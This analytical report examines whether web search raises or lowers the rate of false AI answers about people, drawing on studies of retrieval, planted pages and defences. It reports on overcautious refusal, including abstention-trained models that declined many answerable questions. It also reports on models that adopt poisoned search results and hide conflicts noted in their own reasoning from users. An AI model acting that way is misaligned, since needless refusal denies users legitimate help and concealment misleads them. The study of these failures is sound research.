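Without search, the model mostly abstains when asked about the obscure person, so it is rarely wrong. With search, its rate of false answers is 0.30 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05) + 0.70 × 0.02, or 0.257, about five times as high. For the well-known person, whose recent changes the model missed in training, the same calculation gives 0.037, about an eighth of the rate without search.

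The break-even p is the chance of a bad page at which searching makes no difference. Setting the grounded rate equal to w and solving for p gives:

break-even p = (w − r) / (d + (1 − d)w − r)

For the obscure person, the break-even point is 0.03/0.79, or about 4%, so searching for her adds false answers overall if more than about one search in 26 brings back a bad page. For the well-known person it is 0.28/0.84, so searching adds false answers overall only if more than a third of searches bring back a bad page. If w is smaller than r, there is no break-even point, and searching adds false answers even when every page is sound.

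Abstaining avoids false answers but helps no one. With search, at most 74% of the answers about the obscure person are correct, so the assistant should abstain if a false answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. For the well-known person, the threshold is about 26 times. The harm can easily exceed three times the benefit when the question invites an accusation, because an employer gains little from learning Jane Doe's correct job title, while she may lose a job if the assistant calls her a fraud.

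The formula counts a wrong job title and a false fraud charge as one error each, despite this difference in severity. It also doesn't account for citations making errors more believable. A reader may doubt an unsupported sentence but accept the same sentence with a link to what looks like a newspaper. For the well-known person, neither omission is likely to change the result, because errors made with search would have to be eight times as harmful as errors made without it to cancel the gain. For the obscure person, both omissions probably make searching look better than it is. A model that guesses without searching might get her profession wrong, but a planted page is likely to contain something worse.

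### Pages that are true but don't answer the question

An r of 0.02 is probably too optimistic for obscure people. Many pages about them are accurate but don't contain the answer, and models often answer anyway. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these cases from those in which the retrieved text contains an answer. They call the text sufficient if it contains a plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one.

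Annotators classified the text for 115 deliberately difficult questions, and the researchers then checked how five models answered them. The table gives the results for the three strongest models.

| Model | False answers, sufficient text | False answers, insufficient text | Abstentions, insufficient text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
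| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

The text was insufficient for only 52 questions, so the differences between models are uncertain, and the models date from 2024. But the rates are far above 2%, even for some models given sufficient text. If r were 0.15 in the first example, the grounded rate for the obscure person would be 35%. Searching would raise false answers about her from 5% to 15%, even if nobody had published anything untrue about her.

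Retrieved text also made the models abstain less often. Claude abstained on 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. Gemini's share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. The figures without retrieved text seem to come from FreshQA, a question set that includes many questions whose answers change over time. The figures with retrieved text can't cover all of FreshQA, because Claude's abstentions and reported correct answers would then add up to more than 100%. They may cover only the questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient. If so, the comparison exaggerates the overall effect of searching.

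Search is also partly meant to reduce abstentions. When the text was sufficient, Gemini and GPT-4o answered 89.1% of the FreshQA questions correctly. Even when it was insufficient, they answered more than 40% correctly, sometimes because the text filled a gap in what they already knew. A model that refused to answer whenever the pages were insufficient would lose these correct answers as well as avoiding wrong ones.

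Rashtchian and Juan (2025), describing the same research in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a small open model, gave false answers to 10.2% of questions with no retrieved text and to 66.1% when the retrieved text was insufficient to answer them. This is a large increase, though some of it could come from the questions themselves, since those with insufficient text may be harder than average.

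Mistral 7B, another small model, had a high w to begin with. On a set of questions that require several steps, it gave false answers to 63.6% without retrieved text and 59.4% with it. On a second set, the rate fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Mistral had been guessing most of the time, so the retrieved text could replace few abstentions but correct many errors.

The definition of sufficient text has a further weakness for questions about people. Joren and colleagues point out that a text can be sufficient and still lead to a wrong answer when two people have the same name and the text describes the other one. The report that a dentist called Jane Doe lost her licence would count as sufficient if the question gave only the name. A planted accusation would also count, because it answers the question.

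### Famous and obscure subjects

An early result seems to contradict the two invented examples. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, about facts such as someone's occupation, father or place of birth, and measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. Adding a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph helped most with the least popular subjects. For the most popular ones, it made little difference or made the answers worse.

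The strongest model, a version of GPT-3, answered about 34% of the questions correctly by itself and 41% with the paragraph. Retrieval corrected its answers to 17% of the questions but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on another 10%. When retrieval corrected an answer, the paragraph contained the right answer 88% of the time. As in the later Google study, most of the paragraphs that led the model to a wrong answer didn't contain the right one; only 14% did.

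These results are compatible with the formula, because the conditions were almost the reverse of those in the examples. Wikipedia contains few planted pages, so p was close to zero for everyone. Obscure subjects in this test had entries with few readers, whereas Jane Doe has no entry at all. The facts about popular subjects were mostly stable and already memorised by GPT-3, so there was little left to correct, but the second example describes a famous person whose circumstances have just changed. The study counted only correct answers, so it can't show whether retrieval replaced an abstention with a falsehood.

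Mallen and colleagues got their best result, 46.5% correct, by retrieving a paragraph only for less popular subjects. This rule would work badly for office-holders, because a system following it would not search for someone as popular as Hidalgo, even though her job has changed.

Fame is thus a poor substitute for knowing w and p. Pages about a retired film star and a serving minister may get the same number of views, but only the minister's post, not the star's birthplace, is likely to have changed since the model was trained. For private people, w depends largely on whether the model declines to answer. A model that invents biographies for them could be wrong so often that even mediocre pages would improve its answers.

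### How often models accept a false search result

The adoption rate of 0.8 was also invented, but it is close to what Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found for questions that models can't answer on their own. They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and let them search the live web as often as they liked. Before the results reached the model, another model rewrote them so that they supported a false answer. Three versions of each false answer tested how much plausibility matters:

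| False answer in the search results | Example for "Who is Germany's chancellor?" | Mean adoption rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once correct, or easily confused with the right answer | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| A made-up name, or an implausible number or date | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| The answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% |

Rates for the plausible version ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4 nano. This version is the closest to an outdated source, and its high rates fit what Ahmed and colleagues found with single outdated documents. The invented name is closer to a planted source, and models were much less likely to accept it. That may not help private people. A model can detect that Teslan Fengrave probably doesn't govern Germany because the names of real chancellors appear many times in its training data, but it has no comparable data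 on the deputy mayors of a small town.

Yang and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without searching. On these, models still gave the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named the monkey Albert II after reading the altered results.

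These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the models adopted the false answer when they couldn't answer the question correctly on their own. On average, their closed-book answers were correct 54.7% of the time. If they adopted the false answer in 56.4% of those cases and in 68.0% of cases overall, they must have adopted it in about 82% of the rest. The same calculation gives about 86% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, even though it was the most resistant model overall. It did better than the others largely because it gave more correct closed-book answers and kept to them, which wouldn't help with questions about someone it had no information about.

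The researchers tested the plausible version on four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a smaller set of questions. All four adopted it about half the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without search. Stronger models are therefore less easily misled, but search would still make false answers about the obscure person more common. With d at 0.5, her rate of false answers would be about 17%, compared with 5% without search.

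A real search would usually be less misleading than this experiment. The experiment put the false answer into the results of every search that would have returned the right one, so a model that searched again would apparently find the same false answer. These conditions resemble a data void, or a network of sites that copy each other. When a current page appeared beside the outdated one in Ouyang and colleagues' tests, most models answered most questions correctly. The 68% rate is therefore best read as an upper estimate for well-covered subjects and a fair estimate for people with only one page about them.

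Most readers would see a confident sentence and a link with no warning, because models that adopted a false result told the user about a conflict in only 4.2% of their answers. That figure also includes tests with a calculation tool, and it falls to 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which warned users much more often than any other model. Some models didn't tell users about conflicts that appeared in their own reasoning. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a false search result, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers did.

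### NewsGuard's audits and the end of refusals

NewsGuard has asked the leading chatbots about false news claims since 2024, and its results are the best-known evidence that searching the web has made chatbots less reliable. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the chatbots gaining live web search.

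At least one of the August 2025 claims was about a person, Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. A fabricated story from the Russian operation Storm-1516 attributed an insult about Moldovans to him. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*.

The headline doesn't mention that correct answers also became more common. NewsGuard sorts answers into false claims, non-responses and debunks, so the share of debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. Some increase in false answers was to be expected once the chatbots stopped refusing to answer. In August 2024, 26% of the answers that weren't refusals were false (18 of every 69). If the chatbots had answered the questions they used to refuse with the same accuracy, the overall rate of false answers would have risen from 18% to 26%.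 That is about half of the actual increase, which was to 35%. Web search is only one possible explanation for the rest.

Chance and the choice of claims could also have affected the results, since each audit covers only ten claims. The table includes the two audits that NewsGuard compared, plus those from June and July 2025. The debunk figures for both Augusts are calculated as above.

| Audit | False claim repeated | No answer | Debunked |
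| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The June figures are from NewsGuard (2025), which counted 94 false answers out of 330, and the July figures are from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The chatbots can hardly have improved by eight points in one month and worsened by 15 in the next. If NewsGuard had chosen July for its anniversary comparison, it would have found a two-point increase in false claims and far more debunks than in 2024. In January 2026, the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The company repeated the audit in May with the same 11 chatbots and ten claims, but its announcement did not include a headline rate. The published figures therefore support a rise since 2024, though probably a smaller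 one than the near doubling.

Perplexity's result is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's explanation. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated false claims in 14 of 30 answers (46.67%), with three prompts for each of ten claims. This is the largest change The Decoder mentions. Perplexity was built around web search from the start, so the introduction of search can't have caused the change. Its search engine or models may have become worse, more pages may have supported the false claims used in 2025, or those ten claims may have happened to be harder for it.

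Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that AI companies updated chatbots to answer more prompts and separately gave them web access, and that both changes made the chatbots more accurate for some prompts. The companies made both changes in the same year, and a chatbot can stop refusing because its developer changed its instructions, even if it never searches. To isolate the effect of search, NewsGuard would have to test the same chatbots on the same claims on the same day, with search turned on and off.

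Like the Pravda audit, the August 2025 audit mixed neutral, leading and malicious prompts, according to Euronews. If the three styles were evenly divided, only a third of the prompts were neutral. Prompt wording matters in other tests too. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that six chatbots were much less reliable on emerging news when the prompts were flawed, and that their accuracy varied considerably by world region.

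Even a perfect audit of this kind couldn't show how often chatbots give false answers in general, because NewsGuard chooses claims that are already spreading online. Bad pages therefore exist for every question, and p is unusually high. Its audits are more informative about the adoption rate than about the overall effect of searching. NewsGuard also doesn't conclude that the chatbots should go back to refusing. It told The Decoder's readers that the earlier refusals had "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

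### Tests in which searching reduces errors

Searching helps a great deal when the pages are sound. Yang and colleagues gave six of their models unaltered search results for the same questions, and 94.2% of the answers were correct, compared with an average of about 53% for those models without search. If every incorrect answer was false rather than an abstention, w would be about 0.47, r about 0.06 and, for the plausible false answers, d about 0.75, which would put the break-even p at about one half. Some of the incorrect answers were surely abstentions, so the true value is lower, but for questions like these the web would still have to be very bad before a model did better without it.

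The same is true of many public figures. In Phukan and colleagues' tests, six systems with their own search tools correctly answered at least 90% of direct questions about people who had recently left office. Without search, a model trained before those people left could only have guessed that they had.

Google's AI Overviews also seem to be more accurate than the model that writes them is without search. *The New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI startup, to check the Overviews with SimpleQA, a widely used set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated copy of the newspaper's article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026. The Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, when they used Gemini 3. In Google's own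 tests, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time, compared with 9% for the February Overviews. The two rates may not come from the same questions, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much searching improves accuracy.

Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a version Google corrected. This reasonably answers the first objection, since errors in the benchmark would then make little difference, but it doesn't answer the second. People often ask Google easier questions than SimpleQA's, and the Overviews may well answer those correctly more than 91% of the time.

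The second objection also undermines the article's most quoted figure, that Google produces tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That figure comes from multiplying the error rate by all of Google's searches, more than five trillion a year. The calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview and that every question is as hard as those in SimpleQA.

However, SimpleQA may be too easy a test of answers about people. Each question has one settled answer, and hardly anyone has a motive to publish a false one about, for example, the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. This makes p very low, so the 9% mostly reflects r. Two of the article's examples show how a model can give a false answer about a person even when the right information is available. One Overview stated that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, although he had died and a news headline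 directly below the Overview mentioned it. Another stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's page that lists him.

Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported the answers. Among accurate Overviews, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Webb's more detailed account covers the 1,609 February Overviews for which Oumi could find the exact passages Google had cited. Only 39% of these were both accurate and fully supported. An unsupported claim may still be true, since an Overview may add a correct detail from elsewhere on the page or from the model's memory. But a reader who follows the links often can't confirm the whole answer, even when it is correct.

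These support figures are less certain than the accuracy figures. Oumi used one of its own models to judge support, and it sells tools for building such models. Webb reports that staff checked samples by hand and found few mistakes, but one sample contained only 25 Overviews. Oumi also didn't know exactly what text Gemini had received. If Gemini read the whole page while Oumi looked only at the highlighted passage, some claims Oumi marked as unsupported would have had support.

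In the most recent comparison, chatbots handled propaganda better than traditional search engines did. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left false claims unchallenged less often than traditional search results did. The AI summaries above search results left false claims unchallenged more often than either, although they still challenged them in most cases.

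This comparison matters because a user who can't ask an assistant will usually search the web instead. If an assistant abstains, the employer who asked about Jane Doe may search for her name on Google and find the same accusation. NPR's questions were about state propaganda on current events, which journalists and fact-checkers had already examined. For an accusation that nobody has examined, a list of links might still be safer than a summary, because the employer could see that only one unfamiliar website had made it.

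## What reduces the errors and what it costs

No tested defence keeps every false page out of an assistant's answers, and most also keep out some true ones. A developer can intervene when the search ranks pages, when the model compares them, or when it writes the answer. People with few pages about them have the most to gain from these measures, but they also tend to be harmed by them, because a rule that filters out an unknown attacker's website may also filter out that person's own.

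### Ranking pages by type of source

An ordinary search for an AI system ranks documents by their similarity in meaning to the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied this by a fixed reliability score for each type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d is the document, and λ(s) is the reliability of the document's source type, s. The researchers set the values by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system fetches the 15 most similar documents, reorders them and returns the top five, because reordering only five would return the same five.

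The table applies these values to pages about Jane Doe, with invented similarities.

| Page | Similarity | Reliability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council page that still calls her deputy mayor | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Paid smear on a fake local newspaper, classed as established news | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Her own website, classed as a blog | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same smear, classed as unknown | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

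The only accurate page is the most similar to the question, but it ranks below the outdated page. It also ranks below the smear if the system classifies the fake newspaper as a real one. The formula doesn't correct for jokes on a broadcaster's website or for outdated sources, because a government page still counts as official when it is out of date.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula with ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The per-question results suggest that at least one planted document was still in the top five for every question. Ten questions are too few to establish the size of either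 effect, and the researchers did no significance test.

The planted documents in this test were correctly labelled as AI-generated text or users' posts, both of which the formula penalises heavily. When the researchers gave planted documents more respectable labels, the formula suppressed them less effectively. On the real web, a system has to identify each page's type itself, and the fake London newspapers that Dinneen investigated are designed to pass as real ones.

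Language models may make the same mistake without any formula. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and organisations, and attributed each version to an invented source. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media accounts. Since the newspapers did not exist, a name in the style of "The Herald" was enough to give a source an advantage.

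Preferring established outlets is often sensible, but it works against small outlets and people who answer a false newspaper story on their own websites. If only a village newsletter has reported that a builder takes deposits and disappears, ranking it below his profile in a trade magazine hides what customers most need to know. A fixed bonus for established outlets would probably also concentrate assistants' citations even further. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured their concentration at 0.68 for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity together, on a scale from 0, where every website gets an equal share, to 1, where a single site gets nearly everything.

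Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that prefers new pages, which favors whoever published last. This is useful when a council announces a new deputy mayor, but someone who plants a page can make it as new as they like and publish another after each correction.

### Google's rules on satire and manipulation

Google responded to its best-known mistakes by restricting what its summaries could use. Google's May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* explains why a summary gave an answer about eating rocks. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

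According to the post, Google limited satire and humour in AI Overviews and limited users' posts in answers that could give misleading advice. It also improved its detection of nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an Overview. The post gives no error rates for satire before or after these changes. Its figure of fewer than one violation per seven million unique queries with an Overview covers breaches of Google's content policies, such as harmful or obscene text, so it wouldn't include an Overview with a wrong job title.

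In June 2024, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described a report by The Verge that an Overview was still recommending glue on pizza, now citing a *Business Insider* article about the original mistake. A limit on satire doesn't exclude a serious article that quotes a joke. Roytburg also cites an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that Overviews had fallen from 84% of searches to 15%. Google disputed the figures, saying the searches weren't representative. Showing fewer Overviews is a mild form of abstention, since the user still gets the list of links. In June 2026, Overviews presented horror stories as fact, which suggests that the limits on fiction were still incomplete.

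Google relies on its spam policies to deal with planted pages. According to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that these policies also apply to AI answers in Search. Gizmodo reported that the definition of spam had not previously mentioned AI. It now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and Google warns that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from its results.

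Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). If so, those rules already applied to Germain's hot-dog page in February and did not stop it. According to Dnes.bg, the BBC's follow-up in May still described such manipulation as simple. Nobody seems to have published the success rate of planted pages before and after the new wording, so its effect is unknown.

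Google's policy prohibits deception, so an outdated council page doesn't break it, and neither does a humour column or an accusation whose author sincerely believes it. The policy is better suited to networks of fake sites, because it also prohibits copying other sites' articles to gain rankings and creating many sites to hide that their content is mass-produced. It prohibits cloaking too, the trick used in the SPLX test. But the policy covers only Google's search, and an assistant that uses another index needs its own rules.

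Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its website. This helps an honest local paper's new scoop, but it also helps a paid smear on a respectable site. A separate policy covers outside material placed on a site mainly to exploit the site's ranking. Google says human reviews under that policy are rare, and it doesn't apply the resulting penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area.

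Removing a whole category of source is more thorough but has greater drawbacks. Southern describes a preprint by Cornell Tech researchers who tested defences against recommendations planted in comments on ordinary community pages. They tried excluding user-generated sources, screening them with a language model, and checking the finished report for claims that didn't hold up. None of these stopped the manipulation without making the results worse for users. User-generated sites supplied 17% to 23% of the addresses the search retrieved, so excluding them removes a lot of honest material. The researchers used three open-source research tools in a simulation, and commercial assistants may have better defences.

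For some people, most of the public record is on user-generated sites. A volunteer programmer's work appears mainly in project discussions, and a tradesman's reputation appears mainly in customer reviews. Without those sites, an assistant might have nothing about these people except what a hostile blog has published.

### Counting origins instead of pages

Suppose a fake local newspaper reports that Jane Doe took bribes, and four other websites copy the article. An auditor's report and a court record, each based on its own investigation, clear her. Five pages now support the accusation and two contradict it, but the five share one origin, so counting independent origins gives two to one in her favour.

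Assistants often cite pages as if they were independent when they aren't. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the citations that seemed to confirm each other did not come from at least two independent origins.

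Most copying is innocent. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for at least 18.9% of them, usually because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Editors know that ten papers carrying one agency report count as a single source, but a model given only the articles may treat them as separate sources.

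To test this, Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table gives the share that the models accepted. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1%.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
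| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies also turned abstentions into false answers. When phi4 could answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims with one report and for 4% with three copies. The note about the shared source had almost no effect on the two small models, Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected false claims that came with the note, but it also rejected all the true ones, although it had accepted most claims supported by a single report without a note. A warning label can therefore suppress true information about a person as well as false information. None of these is a leading model any longer, and newer ones may count sources better.

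Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for a more credible source. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between types of source.

A system can also remove the copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues used two detectors for this. The first compares sequences of five words and treats two articles as copies if the overlap is large enough. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. The second looks for new information:

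N = new items in the later article / all items in the later article

N is the share of items in the later article that don't appear in the earlier one, where an item is a name, place, date, figure or quotation. If N is below 0.4, the detector treats the later article as a copy and doesn't count it again. For example, a reworded article with two new items out of ten has an N of 0.2, so it is treated as a copy. A reporter who has spoken to other witnesses might produce an article with six new items out of ten, which has an N of 0.6 and counts as a separate origin.

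The researchers then inserted true and false claims into real news articles and showed the models either all the reports of a claim or one from each group of copies. When shown one report per group, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied false claims, down from 57%, and 14% of the reworded ones, down from 67%. The first result somewhat overstates the benefit, because the same detector had originally selected the groups of copies. When the rewriter had added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims.

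Removing the copies also reduced the share of true claims that the models accepted, from 51% to 49% for phi4 and from 34% to 24% for Llama. Repetition had made Llama more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

The detectors recognised only 17% of the cases in which journalists had rewritten the same agency story or press release, so one statement by an accuser could still count as several reports. Removing copies also made no difference when two sources contained the same lie but hadn't copied each other. Finding out that one person owns both sites would take other evidence, such as company registers.

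An independent source can also have a stake in the matter. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) flags pages whose publishers have a material interest in the question. It scores each page for a particular question instead of giving the whole website a fixed rating. A rival architect's page might raise no concern on building regulations but need checking on whether Jane Doe's professional body has expelled her. The score sets the order in which someone should review pages and isn't the probability that a page is false. This is sensible, because Jane Doe's own denial also comes from an interested party, and an automatic penalty would push it down along with the accusation.

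Requiring two independent origins for every claim would be too strict. Half the true claims in Metales and colleagues' simulation had only one origin, and such a rule rejected nearly all of those. For private people, the share of true claims with a single origin may well be higher. Jane Doe's small regional prize appears only on her professional body's website. A court's judgment is also a single origin, but a strong one.

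### Training a model to deal with conflicting pages

Zhao and colleagues tried to teach a model better habits when its sources overlap or disagree. They score an answer by going through six questions in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages have independent origins?
4. If the pages disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
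5. Does the answer say which source claims what? (If the pages agree, does it state their common claim without exaggerating?)
6. Does it weigh the conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency?

The score is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. For example, a council's 2023 page might list Jane Doe as deputy mayor, while its 2026 announcement and a local newspaper's own report name a successor. An answer that describes all three sources and concludes that she has left the post could score 7. An answer that cited only the 2023 page would fail the second question.

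The researchers trained a small model to give these scores, then used the scores as a reward to train another small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer from fixed sets of documents. A separate model scored the answers to 512 questions before and after this training. The average score rose from 2.8 to 4.2, and the share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19% to 40%.

The handling of conflicts improved less than the overall gain suggests. Answers that failed the first question fell from 186 to 20, so much of the gain came from citing relevant pages at all. Among answers that reached the fourth question, the share that missed a disagreement fell only from 39% to 35%. Perfect scores rose from 25 to 50 out of 512. The score measures how an answer uses its pages, not whether the answer is true, so one based on two independent but outdated pages could earn full marks.

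The scale is also awkward for questions about private people. When all support for a claim comes from one origin, no honest answer can score above 3. A model trained on this reward can score higher by presenting copies as independent confirmation, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their results. A scoring system for questions about people would need to give full marks to an answer that says there is only one source.

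### Declining to answer

Training can make models abstain much more often when their documents don't contain an answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two small models on 1,000 questions before and after such training. The share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained rose from 35.7% to 89.3% for the smaller model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for the larger one.

But the trained models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every other system in the test attempted at least 78.7%. Many of these refusals were needless. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which its untrained version had answered correctly. By these percentages, training gained about 160 correct abstentions and lost about 170 correct answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained models, because their developers trained them to answer only from documents, while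 *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. Developers would probably want that restriction for questions about private people, though.

Ordinary assistants refuse too often as well. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 25.9% of the questions for which its documents were sufficient, and Llama-3.1-8B declined 21.3%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models and stronger reasoners are not consistently better at recognising unanswerable questions, so developers probably can't rely on the next model to solve the problem.

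When pages contradict each other, many models rarely decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues gave the models they tested the option "Can't be answered" for conflicts that no model had enough information to resolve. The average probability of choosing it ranged from 0.2% for two OLMo-2 models to 59.4% for one version of Qwen2.5.

Abstention training of this kind is best suited to pages that are accurate but irrelevant. If the search finds Jane Doe's firm but nothing about her education, a well-trained model will say that it doesn't know where she studied. But a planted page does contain an answer, so a model that abstains only when its documents lack one will repeat the lie. Telling a model to abstain may not help much either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that such instructions fail in small models when the context is misleading.

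### Naming the only source

When an assistant finds only one origin for a claim, it can tell the reader. For Germain's contest, it could have written that the only source for his win was his own website. This is more useful than refusing to answer and more honest than just giving a link, because the reader learns that nobody else has reported the claim. The assistant would first have to remove copies, or five versions of one article would look like five separate reports.

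No published test seems to measure how reliably assistants could do this or how readers would react. Assistants probably do it rarely unless prompted, since the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment hardly ever mentioned a conflict after adopting a false result. ChatGPT's warning about the accusations against Fred Brazeal is a reasonable example to follow, though ChatGPT still repeated the accusations.

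For a prize or a job title, naming the source is probably enough. For a serious accusation against a private person, the answer should also depend on the question, as in Brazeal's case. If a bribery claim about Jane Doe comes from a single unfamiliar website, an assistant can leave it out of a general answer about her. If an employer asks about the claim itself, silence could look like confirmation, so it is better to name the website and say that no independent report supports the claim.

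This approach will sometimes protect the wrong person. The village newsletter may be right about the builder, and a customer who asks a general question about him would not learn what it reported. Exempting court records and regulators' decisions would reduce the harm, since these are serious evidence even when they are the only source. The exemption wouldn't help in the weeks or years before a court acts, when a local reporter may be the only person who has spoken to the victims.

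Refusing to discuss a name at all is cruder, though a company with a legal duty to correct false statements might find it the easiest response to a complaint. It would stop the bribery claim, but it would also hide Jane Doe's buildings, her prize and any report that clears her. It would also block information about the dentist with the same name, including the true report that she lost her licence, which her patients have good reason to want.

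A narrower block could cover only the claim Jane Doe has shown to be false, so the assistant could still answer other questions about her. The company would have to recognise the claim in different wording and keep checking for it.
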